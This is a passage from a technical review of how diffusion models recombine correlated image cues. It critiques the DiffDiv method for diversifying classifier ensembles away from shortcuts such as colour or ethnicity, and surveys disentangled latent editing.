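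The individual samples are better evidence that recombination happens, since it is easy to see that a square is green, but they do not show how often it happens. Individual UTKFace samples are harder to judge. The two age groups meet at a cut-off, so a face only slightly younger than the training faces in its group can count as a new combination. A few wrong age labels would also put real exceptions into the training set, making the correlation incomplete.

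### Recombined samples are not a disentangled code

In the workshop paper, Scimeca and colleagues interpret the new combinations as evidence of "innate disentangling capabilities" in the models' latent space, their internal code. In the longer paper, they say only that the samples suggest a potential for such capabilities, and they leave the mechanism to future work. The weaker wording is more appropriate because a model can recombine cues without a disentangled code, and the reverse is also possible.

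A generator's code could be a single number from 1 to 81, with one number for each DSprites cell in scrambled order. If it draws the numbers at random, it generates every combination, but no part of its code corresponds to colour, and no fixed change to the number turns a red object green while keeping its shape. Another generator could have separate settings for colour and shape but always set both to the same class. Its code would be perfectly disentangled, but all of its samples would be diagonal.

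In a diffusion model, "latent space" could mean the starting noise, which has as many dimensions as the image, or the U-Net's internal activations, which are recomputed at every denoising step. Testing whether either is disentangled requires changing part of it and checking whether only one cue changes in the image. Methods for editing one cue at a time attempt this. An ensemble that needs off-diagonal images to disagree on would not require a disentangled latent space, because recombined samples would be enough.

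### What might cause the errors

Networks may learn the separate cues before they learn which cues occur together. Okawa and colleagues studied the timing of such learning in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) by training conditional diffusion models, which receive a description of the wanted image as extra input, on simple synthetic pictures. The ability to generate unseen combinations appeared suddenly, which they attribute to the success rates for individual concepts multiplying together. If a model gets each of three concepts right half of the time, and independently, it gets all three right in 12.5% of its images. When it gets each concept right 90% of the time, this rises to 73%.

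*Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) reproduces several of these observations in a much simpler task that can be analysed mathematically. A network learns to output its own input, a point from one of several Gaussian clusters whose centres form a regular structure. The network learns the concepts one after another, and the structure of the data affects how quickly it learns each.

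Neither result covers complete correlation. *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the concepts in Okawa and colleagues' study as independent. In a diagonal set, however, the cues never vary separately, and the models of Scimeca and colleagues receive no description naming the cues. One extrapolation is that a network might at first denoise colour and shape more or less separately, as the second denoiser in the two-number example does, and learn the correlation later because doing so lowers the loss further. This would produce an originative stage followed by an exact one, but nobody has tracked the two cues inside the DSprites model to confirm it.

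Kamb and Ganguli (2024) instead attribute new combinations to the architecture. In their account, a convolutional denoiser is local (it estimates each pixel from a small patch around it) and translation-equivariant (it treats a patch the same way wherever it lies). Different parts of a generated image can therefore match different training images, forming a mosaic that as a whole resembles no training image.

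This mechanism can work even when cues are completely correlated, provided that they are in different parts of the image. In the joined images of digits and vehicles, for example, a denoiser that never sees both halves at once cannot learn which digit goes with which vehicle. The same reasoning applies to the two-number example. The model could also produce new combinations of size and colour, because a patch inside a large object looks the same as a patch inside a smaller one.

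The green square is a harder case because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. If green objects in the training set are never squares, no training image contains a green right-angled corner. A strictly local denoiser could still assemble something close to a square from patches so small that nearly all edges look straight, but it would have no examples of green corners to follow. A U-Net is also not strictly local, because it processes shrunken copies of the image in which distant regions are closer together. Locality may therefore explain some of the new combinations on DSprites, but probably not all.

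Bonnaire and colleagues (2025) identify two time scales in training. A diffusion model starts to generate good new images after an early point and starts to reproduce its training images only after a later one. The interval between the two resembles the originative stage, but the new images need not contain new cue combinations. A model trained on a diagonal set could generalise well by generating red squares at positions it has never seen, without ever generating a green square. *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classes both this work and that of Kamb and Ganguli as studies of new images within the training distribution.

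Memorisation limits recombination, since a model that only copies diagonal images cannot produce new cue combinations. Jeong and colleagues found nearly complete memorisation in all their tasks when they trained on 2,000 images. Their networks have about 90 million parameters, ten times as many as the U-Net of Scimeca and colleagues, so their result does not apply directly to it. Still, with 1,634 faces, stopping training early may be necessary to get any new images at all.

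### Models that keep to the correlation

Han and colleagues ran the experiment closest to that of Scimeca and colleagues but got a different result. They trained unconditional U-Net diffusion models on four kinds of 32 × 32 pixel drawings, with 4,000 training images for the first kind and 2,000 for each of the others. Every drawing follows a coarse rule and an exact one. In the first kind, the coarse rule is that the sun and the shadow of a pole lie on opposite sides of the pole, and the exact rule is that the sun, the top of the pole and the end of the shadow lie on a straight line.

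The team generated 2,000 images per task. Their program isolated the objects in each image by colour, discarded the image as invalid if an object was missing, and otherwise measured the objects' positions and sizes. In the table, $R^2$ describes how closely these measurements follow the exact rule, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Drawing | Coarse rule | Invalid images | Violations of the coarse rule | $R^2$, exact rule |
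|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, pole and shadow | sun and shadow on opposite sides | 30.15% | 1 | 0.85 |
| Two rectangles | left one longer | 40.45% | 0 | 0.83 |
| Two touching circles | different radii | 41.75% | 0 | 0.57 |
| Two squares | upper one smaller | 24.90% | 0 | 0.79 |

Only one of about 5,255 valid images broke a coarse rule. The models reproduced proportions imprecisely, but they almost never produced a kind of arrangement absent from the training data. Ten of the sun drawings met the exact rule to within 1%, and the team's comparison with the nearest training images indicated that these ten were new rather than copies. The pattern held with transformer denoisers, larger images and training sets of up to 40,000 images.

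These rules are not diagonal sets. Three of them compare two sizes, and only the sun drawings have a rule about which sides of the pole two objects are on. The result on that task is still hard to explain by locality, because the sun and the shadow are apart, so a local denoiser should often have placed them on the same side.

Part of the disagreement with Scimeca and colleagues may come from how images were counted. Han and colleagues discarded between a quarter and two-fifths of their images as invalid, and some of those may have been failed recombinations. The DSprites oracle could not reject images, so it would have assigned every one to a cell. Applying a validity check to the DSprites samples at each stage of training would show how much of the difference remains.

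Han and colleagues also prove that a certain two-layer network cannot learn an exact rule. Their data consist of patches, and the first two have lengths that always add up to 1:

$$\lVert x^{(1)}\rVert + \lVert x^{(2)}\rVert = 1.$$

The network in the proof denoises each patch independently, so it has no access to the relation between the two lengths, and an error remains after training. This fits the imprecise proportions in the drawings. It fits less well with the drawings following the coarse rules, since a network that processed the sun and the shadow separately would violate those too.

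### Asking for an unseen combination

Conditional models permit a stricter test, because the experimenter can request a missing combination and check whether it appears. *CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) uses images of handwritten digits in ten colours. A standard model trained on all 100 combinations generated the requested digit and colour in 99.98% of cases. When trained on only some of the combinations, it did so for 33.14% of requests for unseen ones. This is well above the 1% expected from picking a digit and a colour at random, so the model recombined the two to some extent.

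Gaudi and colleagues also tried to build the combination from its parts. They added the score for images of the wanted colour, $c_1$, to the score for images of the wanted digit, $c_2$, and subtracted the score for images in general:

$$\nabla\log p(x\mid c_1, c_2) = \nabla\log p(x\mid c_1) + \nabla\log p(x\mid c_2) - \nabla\log p(x).$$

The formula is valid if the two attributes are independent given the image. It succeeded in only 7.40% of the unseen cases. According to Gaudi and colleagues, this was because the model had learned the correlation, so its score for one attribute also contained information about the other. They added a penalty to the training loss for any difference between the two sides of the formula, and this raised the success rate to 52.38%.

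On CelebA, the training data included every combination of gender and smile except smiling men. The standard model produced a smiling man in 2.51% of attempts, and the model trained with the penalty did so in 8.63%. These training data were more informative than a diagonal set, which would also have left out non-smiling women.

In both experiments, each combination in the training data has a neighbour that differs in only one attribute. Complete correlation removes these neighbours, and the formula then fails. If every green object is a heart and every heart is green, the labels "green" and "heart" apply to the same images, so $p(x\mid \text{green}) = p(x\mid \text{heart})$. If red and square are tied in the same way, a request for a green square combines the score for green hearts with the score for red squares. The labels don't determine which property of the green hearts to keep, so the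 model could succeed only through a bias built into the network.

Jeong and colleagues varied how many cue combinations were missing from the training data. Their rendered scenes pair ten classes of one cue with ten of another: the colours of a sphere and a cube, the colour and number of spheres, or the colour of a sphere and its direction from a reference sphere. The 100 combinations form a grid with ten diagonals, of which the team withheld 0, 1, 3, 5 or 8. Accuracy on unseen combinations fell as they withheld more diagonals, in every task and with every size of training set. Training on 100,000 images instead of 10,000 helped but did not stop the decline.

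The models did best with the colours of two separate objects, where a wrong colour was usually similar to the correct one. With numbers, they tended to draw one sphere too many or too few, and their mistakes with directions had no clear pattern. With pairs of everyday objects that never occurred together in training, the model often drew only one of the two.

The hardest of these settings leaves two diagonals, so each class of one cue still appears with two classes of the other. WCST-ML leaves only one diagonal, so recombination would be even rarer there if the trend continued. The comparison is not exact, though, because Jeong and colleagues kept the version of each model with the best validation accuracy, and so may have missed a period of recombination earlier in training. Scimeca and colleagues chose a version from the stage when recombined images were still common.

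*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) gives two possible reasons why adding scores fails. The sum of scores for noisy images is generally not the correct score for the combination, and the network's scores may be wrong in regions where it had few training examples. To separate the two, the team used Gaussian distributions, for which the exact scores are known. They chose a case in which adding scores is valid but the target lies mostly outside the training data, and measured the distance between the samples and the target.

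Exact scores gave a distance of 0.11, and scores learned from 10,000 examples gave 0.39. When the training data covered the target, the learned scores gave 0.07. The experiment also tested a correction that runs many candidate samples in parallel and favours those that appear to fit the target. It made no difference here with exact scores, but with learned scores and 256 candidates it raised the distance to 2.82 by amplifying the network's errors. Better sampling therefore does not make up for missing combinations in the training data.

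Soiffer and colleagues repeated the test on realistic pictures of rooms. In the hardest setting, a couch and a second object appeared together in some training images, but in under 2% of those in each group. The generated rooms sometimes showed both a couch and a framed painting, which occupy different parts of the picture. They never showed both a couch and a coffee table, which would occupy the same floor space. Many of the generated objects were badly warped.

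## Using diffusion images to make an ensemble disagree

A diversification objective needs images on which the cues conflict, and a diffusion model trained on a diagonal set sometimes generates them. DiffDiv therefore trains an ensemble to label the diagonal images correctly and to disagree on the diffusion model's samples, so nobody has to collect a separate disagreement set.

Scimeca and colleagues first described the method in the 2023 workshop paper. They later expanded the paper and presented the longer version in 2025 at a workshop on shortcut learning at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The two versions use nearly the same procedure but report very different numbers.

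### Procedure

The first step is to train a diffusion model on the diagonal set and stop in the originative stage, when some samples still combine cues in new ways. Scimeca and colleagues stopped after 100 epochs for DSprites and 800 for UTKFace. They generated about 100,000 samples for diversification and analysis without filtering them, so the disagreement set contains recombined, diagonal and malformed images.

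They then train 100 ResNet-18 networks at the same time. Each network has its own weights and its own optimiser, to encourage the networks to develop differently. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{xent}}$ is the cross-entropy on the labelled diagonal images and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$ is the diversification objective on the generated images, which need no labels. The weight $\gamma$ has the same role as $\alpha$ in DivDis and D-BAT.

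For comparison, the team trained one ensemble without a diversification objective and others with real off-diagonal images as the disagreement set. The runs with real images show what an objective can achieve without a generator. According to the supplement, the real set was 30% the size of the original training data, or about 10,500 shapes and 490 faces. The generated and real sets may therefore differ in size as well as origin.

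### Five objectives

Let $f_i$ be the class probabilities that network $i$ outputs for an image, $\bar f$ their average over all $M$ networks, and $\hat y_i$ the class to which network $i$ gives the highest probability. Two of the objectives reward distance from the average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{l_1} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \lVert f_i - \bar f\rVert_1, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{l_2} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \lVert f_i - \bar f\rVert_2^2 .$$

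Two others compare the networks in pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j}\big(\mathrm{CE}(f_i,\hat y_j) + \mathrm{CE}(f_j,\hat y_i)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{kl}} = -\sum_{i\neq j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_i\,\Vert\,f_j).$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}(f_i,\hat y_j)$ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that network $i$ gives to the class network $j$ predicts, so it is large when that probability is low. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

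The fifth objective, called div, comes from DivDis. It uses the mutual information $I$ and the label-frequency term $R$ defined for that method:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j) + \sum_i R(f_i).$$

The formulas for cross and div differ between versions and seem to contain slips, so the forms above follow the verbal descriptions. In the workshop paper's formula for cross, the chosen class is the second argument of one cross-entropy and the first argument of the other. Whichever argument is taken as the target, one of the two terms would then be infinite for almost any pair of predictions. For div, the workshop paper weights the two terms separately, while the revision drops these weights and scales both terms by $\gamma$.

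The objectives also differ in how strongly they reward confidence. The table gives their values for two networks and two classes on a single image. For cross and kl, the values are per ordered pair of networks.

| Predictions | $l_1$ | $l_2$ | cross | kl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class, each with probability 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Opposite classes, each with probability 0.9 | −0.80 | −0.32 | −2.30 | −1.76 |
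| Opposite classes, each with probability 0.99 | −0.98 | −0.48 | −4.61 | −4.50 |

In this example $l_1$ cannot fall below −1 or $l_2$ below −0.5, but cross and kl have no lower limit. Two networks that already contradict each other can keep lowering cross and kl by becoming more certain. This may be why the team used a much smaller $\gamma$ for kl (0.1 on shapes and 0.2 on faces) than for $l_1$ (5.0 on both). The div objective cannot be computed from a single image because it depends on how often each combination of answers occurs. It rewards answers that are independent of each other, while the other four reward answers that differ.

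A hundred networks can't all give different answers when there are only two or three classes. With two classes, at most 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs can disagree on an image, when the networks split evenly. With three classes, the maximum is 3,333. The four objectives that reward different answers therefore push the ensemble towards an even split on every image in the disagreement set. If the image is diagonal, an even split means that half of the networks misclassify it in a two-class task, and about two-thirds in a three-class task. These objectives therefore cause some loss of accuracy unless nearly all the generated images are recombined.

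### How many models left the shortcut

Scimeca and colleagues assigned each network to the cue on which it had the highest accuracy. The table shows the percentage of networks assigned to a cue other than the shortcut, which is colour on DSprites and ethnicity on UTKFace. The figures in brackets are the ensemble's mean percentage accuracy on held-out diagonal images.

| Collection and objective | 2023, generated | 2023, real | 2025, generated | 2025, real |
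|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSprites, none | 0 (100.0) | 0 (100.0) | 0 (100.0) | 0 (100.0) |
| DSprites, $l_1$ | 21 (67.6) | 33 (62.1) | 11 (78.4) | 9 (81.3) |
| DSprites, $l_2$ | 22 (69.5) | 22 (68.3) | 7 (76.2) | 16 (72.9) |
| DSprites, cross | 11 (80.3) | 10 (79.1) | 4 (85.6) | 1 (86.5) |
| DSprites, kl | 25 (61.8) | 32 (58.3) | 11 (78.6) | 9 (82.2) |
| DSprites, div | 6 (90.4) | 9 (74.4) | 6 (91.6) | 14 (81.8) |
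| UTKFace, none | 0 (93.1) | 0 (93.1) | 0 (92.0) | 0 (92.0) |
| UTKFace, $l_1$ | 38 (65.5) | 37 (70.5) | 23 (81.6) | 38 (84.7) |
| UTKFace, $l_2$ | 41 (65.9) | 38 (69.8) | 17 (75.7) | 37 (79.8) |
| UTKFace, cross | 1 (89.7) | 19 (90.4) | 6 (83.6) | 29 (86.5) |
| UTKFace, kl | 46 (58.8) | 41 (60.4) | 6 (83.7) | 24 (81.8) |
| UTKFace, div | 2 (88.6) | 8 (90.3) | 2 (82.6) | 6 (85.9) |

In the 2025 results with generated images, at most 11% of the networks stopped relying on colour in DSprites, at most 23% stopped relying on ethnicity in UTKFace, and at most 9% stopped relying on pale skin in CelebA. Accuracy on diagonal images, in which all the cues agree with the label, usually fell, by 8 to 24 percentage points on DSprites and by 8 to 16 on UTKFace.

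The revised abstract claims that the method is "sufficient to remove dependence on shortcut cues". An earlier version restricted the claim to "primary shortcut cues". Neither wording describes the ensembles as a whole, because in the best case 77 of the 100 networks still followed ethnicity, and so would a majority vote. The claim is more defensible for individual members. Ordinary training produced no networks that favoured another cue, while DiffDiv produced a few, which is useful to a developer who can identify them. But a higher score on another cue does not prove that a network has stopped using the shortcut. For example, a network that scores 65% on gender and 60% on ethnicity would count as having stopped following ethnicity.

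The revision also reports accuracy gains of 0.45 to 8.16 percentage points on the averted cues, which are apparently the cues other than the shortcut. In a two-class task, a network that switches completely from ethnicity to gender raises its accuracy on gender from 50% to 100%. If the gains are averages over 100 networks, the largest corresponds to about 16 complete switches and the smallest to about one. The gains are therefore consistent with a small minority of networks changing cue.

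Most of the networks that stopped using the shortcut switched to the next cue in the order of preference. On UTKFace, the 23% that stopped using ethnicity with $l_1$ all switched to gender, and no more than 1% of the networks in any 2025 ensemble trained on generated images switched to age. On DSprites, no more than 2% switched to shape or to orientation. If the intended cue is shape, an ensemble of 100 might contain two networks that use it, or none. The div objective, which kept the highest accuracy on DSprites, made networks switch only to scale.

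### Equally diverse predictions, different cues

Scimeca and colleagues also compared how diverse the ensembles' predictions were with generated and real images. Diversity with generated images was almost always within 5% of diversity with real ones, and with either kind it was typically more than 50% higher than without a diversification objective. This comparison is the main basis for their claim that generated images work about as well as collected ones.

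The cue assignments support the claim on DSprites but not on UTKFace. Averaged over the five objectives in the 2025 results, 8% of the DSprites networks moved away from colour with generated images and 10% with real ones. On UTKFace, the averages were 11% with generated images and 27% with real ones. The cross objective moved 29 networks away from ethnicity with real images but only 6 with generated ones. Predictions can evidently become more diverse without many networks changing cue, for example if networks that still rely mainly on ethnicity make different errors.

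The two versions also report different effect sizes. With the kl objective and generated faces, the share of networks that relied on a cue other than ethnicity fell from 46% in the 2023 version to 6% in the 2025 version, while the ensemble's accuracy on diagonal images rose. The share also fell with the other distance-based objectives, from 38% to 23% for $l_1$ and from 41% to 17% for $l_2$. A weaker penalty in the later experiments would explain both the lower shares and the higher accuracy, since the networks would fit the labels better and stay closer to ordinary training. But the result for the ensemble trained without a disagreement objective also changed slightly, from 93.1% to 92.0%, so the penalty may not be the only difference.

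Each number in the table seems to come from a single ensemble. Its 100 networks train together and influence each other through the loss, so they are not independent trials. The usual error estimate for a percentage may therefore be much too small. Training several ensembles per setting would show how much of the difference between objectives, and between the two papers, is due to chance.

### When to stop the diffusion model

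The team tested how the choice of diffusion model matters by training ensembles on samples from models saved after different numbers of epochs. Prediction diversity peaked at about 20 epochs for DSprites and about 800 for UTKFace, and was lower for models that were barely trained or trained much longer. The main DSprites ensembles used the model saved at 100 epochs, the end of its useful interval, so they may not show the method at its best.

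The result for barely trained models supports the suspicion that many burn-in samples the oracle counted as off-diagonal were unrecognisable blobs. Networks can disagree about blobs without changing how they classify real faces.

Scimeca and colleagues suggest using the ensemble to decide when to stop training the diffusion model. A developer would train an ensemble on samples from each of several saved diffusion models, then choose the diffusion model that increases diversity most with little loss of accuracy. For DSprites, this rule selects roughly the same epochs as the oracle. UTKFace has no oracle count, so agreement is untested on that dataset. The rule also requires training a new ensemble for each saved model, and it counts any kind of diversity, including diversity that does not involve a change of cue.

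Across all five objectives, ensembles with more diverse predictions tended to be less accurate on diagonal images. The div objective had a slightly better trade-off than the others. Scimeca and colleagues acknowledge the loss of accuracy as a limitation and describe model selection as a partial remedy.

### Would more images help?

Another experiment enlarged the disagreement set to the size of the diagonal training set. The text compares the new result for div on faces with an original 6%, which is the figure for real images (the figure for generated images is 2%), so the experiment appears to have used only real off-diagonal images. It therefore does not show whether generating more images would help.

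Even with real images, the benefit was uneven across objectives. In the revision, the share of networks that moved away from ethnicity rose from 6% to 24% with div, from 24% to 32% with kl and from 37% to 42% with $l_2$. It fell from 29% to 27% with cross and from 38% to 34% with $l_1$. On DSprites, the share that moved away from colour rose by 1 to 7 percentage points with four of the objectives and fell by 2 points with $l_2$.

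In the workshop paper, the cross objective gained most on faces, rising from 19% to 39%, while div hardly changed, from 8% to 9%. Scimeca and colleagues suggested at the time that faces need more examples because their features are more complex. That may be true, but it does not explain why different objectives benefited in the two papers. Variation between training runs, or the different weights on the objectives, could explain some of the difference.

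### Networks that fail the task

The highest-accuracy criterion assigns a cue even to a network that has failed to learn the task, so a high share of networks that left the shortcut is weak evidence when diagonal accuracy is low.

Some networks in the 2023 kl ensemble trained on generated faces probably did worse than guessing. The paper reports a mean of 58.8% and a standard deviation of 26 points, presumably across networks. If every network had scored between 50% and 100%, the standard deviation could be at most 19 points with that mean. The same calculation applies to the kl ensemble trained on real faces, which had a mean of 60.4% and a standard deviation of 24 points, against a maximum of about 20.

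A network with much less than 50% accuracy on a two-class task distinguishes the classes to some extent but tends to swap their labels. The kl objective encourages this, because swapping the labels makes the network disagree with the networks that label the image correctly.

Networks that reverse a cue also distort the cue count. Suppose a network always outputs the opposite of the ethnicity class. Across the full grid of faces, its accuracy is 0% for ethnicity and 50% for both gender and age. The criterion therefore assigns it to gender or age, even though ethnicity fully determines its output. In the 2023 kl ensemble trained on generated faces, the networks not assigned to ethnicity were split almost evenly between age and gender. An even split would be expected if many of them were reversed or giving random outputs, but it doesn't prove that they were.

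The 2025 results are more convincing for faces. With $l_1$, the networks' mean accuracy on diagonal images was 81.6%, with a standard deviation of 11 points, so at most 11 networks could have had an accuracy of 50% or less. Since 23 networks stopped relying on ethnicity, at least 12 of them did better than guessing. All 23 were classed as relying on gender, whereas if they had been guessing, some would have been classed as relying on age.

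The DSprites results are less clear. With kl, the mean of 78.6% and standard deviation of 20 points would allow about 16 networks to score at or below the guessing level of 33.3%, more than the 11 that switched from colour to another cue. However, ten of those 11 switched to scale, which suggests that they had learned it rather than guessed. With $l_2$, seven networks switched from colour: three to scale, two to shape and two to orientation. Guessing could easily produce this pattern.

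The supplement shows profiles of individual networks. Some networks that relied less on the main shortcut relied more on another named cue, such as scale or age, but others did not. Scimeca and colleagues think those other networks relied on image features the test did not cover, but these networks may also have learned very little.

### Tuning with real off-diagonal images

DiffDiv is meant for use when off-diagonal images are unavailable or expensive, but the team used such images to choose $\gamma$. For each objective, they trained ensembles of 100 networks with values of $\gamma$ between 0.001 and 10, using real images with decorrelated cues as the disagreement set. They measured accuracy on diagonal validation images and prediction diversity on a separate set of decorrelated images, and chose the value at which the accuracy and diversity curves crossed.

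The images needed no labels, but they were the kind of data that the generated images are supposed to replace, so a developer with only a diagonal set could not repeat this search. The choice of $\gamma$ matters because the selected values varied between datasets, even for the same objective. For div, $\gamma$ was 0.5 on DSprites and 5.0 on UTKFace, and for cross it was 0.5 and 2.0. Using the DSprites value on UTKFace would therefore make div ten times weaker.

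The crossing point is also somewhat arbitrary because it depends on how the two curves are scaled. Doubling the scale for diversity alone would usually change the selected $\gamma$. And a $\gamma$ that balances accuracy and diversity on real images may be wrong for generated ones, which contain a different mixture of cues.

One could instead tune with held-out generated images and diagonal accuracy alone. This would test the method under the conditions it was designed for. The results might be worse than the published ones, or better if tuning on real images led to a value that doesn't suit the generated set.

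### The share of recombined images

The disagreement set contains ordinary diagonal images as well as recombined ones, and their proportions determine its spurious ratio. With two binary cues, every recombined image shows a conflict between the shortcut and the intended cue, and every diagonal image shows agreement. If a share $p$ of the images is recombined, the spurious ratio is

$$r = 1-p.$$

For $p = 0.2$, the ratio is 0.8. Benoit and colleagues found that DivDis worked best at a ratio of 0.5 and D-BAT at 0, and that the performance of both fell to chance as the ratio approached 1.

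The table shows what each loss rewards at a ratio of 0.8. The first network follows the shortcut, and each row is a candidate for the second. D-BAT is not among DiffDiv's five objectives, but like kl it rewards opposite answers. The D-BAT and kl values assume that each network gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9. The mutual information values assume definite predictions.

| Second network | Agrees with the first on | Mutual information | D-BAT | kl, per ordered pair |
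|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the shortcut | 80% diagonal + 20% recombined | 0.69 | 1.71 | 0 |
| Follows the intended cue | 80% diagonal | 0.19 | 1.41 | −0.35 |
| Follows the intended cue, but misclassifies 37.5% of the diagonal images | 50% in total | 0 | 0.96 | −0.88 |
| Reverses the shortcut | no images | 0.69 | 0.20 | −1.76 |

Mutual information is still lower when the second network uses the intended cue than when it copies the shortcut. But it reaches its minimum when the networks agree on only half of the images, and the recombined images supply only 20 of the 50 percentage points of disagreement this requires. The second network can supply the rest, and so become independent of the first, by misclassifying 37.5% of the diagonal images. The training labels discourage this, so the likely result is a compromise in which the second network loses some accuracy.

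D-BAT and kl reward reversing the shortcut more strongly. Switching from the shortcut to the intended cue creates disagreement on 20% of the images, and then reversing the diagonal images adds another 80%, so the second step reduces the loss four times as much as the first. At a confidence of 0.9, reversing the shortcut gives a lower total D-BAT loss than following the intended cue once the weight on disagreement exceeds about 1.8, compared with 2.9 on a balanced set. Avoiding this failure therefore requires a smaller weight when the share of diagonal images is high.

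With more cues, a recombined image may not separate the shortcut from the intended cue. In the UTKFace grid, any two cues differ in four of the six off-diagonal cells. If the recombined faces are spread evenly over all six, $p = 0.2$ gives a ratio of about 0.87, and a ratio of 0.5 requires $p = 0.75$. For DSprites, $p = 0.2$ gives about 0.86. Real images drawn evenly from the off-diagonal cells have ratios of about 0.33 on UTKFace and 0.31 on DSprites. The much lower ratio for real faces could explain why they moved more networks away from ethnicity.

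The value $p = 0.2$ is only an example, because the actual share on faces is unknown. Filtering out diagonal images would lower the ratio, but a filter has to recognise each cue separately. A classifier trained on the diagonal set can't do that reliably, and a developer with separate labels for the cues would already have much of the missing information. Sampling from an earlier stage of diffusion training raises the apparent share of recombined images but also the share of malformed ones.

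### Real training images, generated disagreement images

The labelled images are real, and the disagreement images come from a generator. This makes DiffDiv vulnerable to the failure that Pagliardini and colleagues described for D-BAT, in which a network learns to tell the two sets apart because that is easier than learning another cue. A network could follow ethnicity on every real face and change its answer only when it detects a generator's artefacts, such as blurred edges or unusual fine texture.

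Networks can learn to rely on a single altered pixel, so they may well detect such artefacts. Real off-diagonal images come from the same collection as the training images and don't have these artefacts, which may be another reason they have a greater effect on faces.

The published results do not isolate the effect of artefacts in the generated images. One test would be to train on generated diagonal images, or to add noise to the real training images and restore them with the same diffusion model, so that the training images and the generated off-diagonal images have similar artefacts. If more networks then changed cue, artefacts were probably part of the problem. It would also help to measure diversity separately on generated and real off-diagonal images, because a network that reacts only to artefacts would disagree with the others on the generated images but not on the real ones.

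### Follow-up work

DiffDiv seems to have no published independent replication, although a limited search of preprints could have missed one. The evidence therefore comes from two papers by the team that developed the method, and the two papers' results differ substantially.

The closest follow-up is by Rubinstein and colleagues and shares four authors with DiffDiv. They mention generated disagreement data as an earlier approach but say it remains unclear how to apply such methods to realistic large-scale tasks. Their method uses hard training images rather than generated ones, so it cannot replace DiffDiv on a diagonal set.

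They trained groups of five models on ImageNet, with real, unlabelled images from ImageNet-R as the disagreement set, then tested the averaged predictions on ImageNet-R. Accuracy was 45.2% with the D-BAT loss and 41.8% with the DivDis loss, compared with 44.7% for a single ordinary model and 46.5% for five ordinary models trained with different settings. Disagreement training therefore gave little or no advantage, even with images from the test collection. They trained only the last two layers of each model and did not measure which cues the models used, so the experiment is not a test of DiffDiv. Still, it gives little reason to expect that generated images alone would make disagreement training effective on a large collection of natural images.

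## Changing one cue at a time in a diffusion model's latent code

DiffDiv depends on whatever cue combinations a diffusion model generates. Another approach is to start from a real image and change a single cue, such as replacing the grass with sand in a photograph of a cow. The result is a counterfactual image, which differs from the original in only one property. To make one, a program needs a code for the image in which the ground can be changed without changing the animal.

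### What a disentangled code is

Suppose that $K$ cues with values $g_1,\dots,g_K$ describe an image $x$, and that an encoder turns the image into a list of numbers $r(x)$. The representation is disentangled if one can order the numbers so that

$$r_k(x) = \phi_k(g_k), \qquad k = 1,\dots,K,$$

where each function $\phi_k$ is invertible. Each number then determines one cue and stays the same when the others change. Many editing methods use a looser version, in which each cue has a direction $v_k$ in the code and a step along $v_k$ changes only that cue. Neither version requires the cues to be independent.

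Unlabelled images are not enough to find such a code. Take two independent cues, $z_1$ and $z_2$, that both follow the standard normal distribution, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The rotated numbers are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that first undoes the rotation generates the same images with the same probabilities, but changing $z_1'$ alters both cues. A method that has only the images cannot tell the two codes apart. Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved more generally that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions about the data or the model.

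*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) reports such a rotation for drawings of a small square at a random position on a plain background. Singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions in which a set of codes varies most, gave separate directions for the brightness of the square and of the background. But it mixed horizontal and vertical position, because two diagonal axes describe a position just as well as a horizontal and a vertical axis.

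Correlation between the cues adds a second problem. Träuble and colleagues (2021) found that codes learned from correlated data tend to reflect the correlation. Many unsupervised methods look for statistically independent numbers, and a disentangled code for correlated cues does not consist of independent numbers. For two cues with values $\pm1$, equal class frequencies and correlation $\rho$, the covariance matrix and its main directions are

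$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&\rho\\ \rho&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1)\ \text{with variance } 1+\rho, \qquad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,-1)\ \text{with variance } 1-\rho.$$

For any positive $\rho$ below 1, SVD therefore returns the sum and the difference of the cues instead of the cues themselves. If the cues agree in 98% of the images, $\rho$ is 0.96 and the sum accounts for 98% of the variance. When the cues are completely correlated, the difference has no variance, so an editing method needs another source of information to separate them, usually labels or an encoder pretrained on other images.

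### Where a diffusion model holds an editable code

One candidate for the latent code is the starting noise. DDIM sampling is deterministic, so running it backwards from a real image gives the noise that would generate that image (DDIM inversion). This noise mostly encodes low-level structure, so it is hard to find a direction in it that changes the ground or the animal.

Kwon and colleagues instead edit the bottleneck of the U-Net, the middle layer, where the image is smallest. They found that adding a suitable vector there can change an attribute such as a smile, and that the same vector works on different images. The program has to repeat the edit at every denoising step.

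A diffusion autoencoder adds a separate encoder that compresses the image into a short vector. The denoiser receives this vector at every step, along with the noisy image. The vector is meant to hold high-level content and the inverted noise the rest, such as pose and texture, but training does not guarantee this division.

### Causal editing and semantic abduction

Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, place such edits in a structural causal model. In this framework, each variable is a function of its direct causes, or parents, and of an independent noise term. For an image $x$, the parents $\mathrm{pa}$ are attributes such as age or hairstyle. A counterfactual takes three steps. Abduction finds the noise that, together with the real attributes, produces the real image. Action sets an attribute to a new value, and prediction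 regenerates the image from the same noise:

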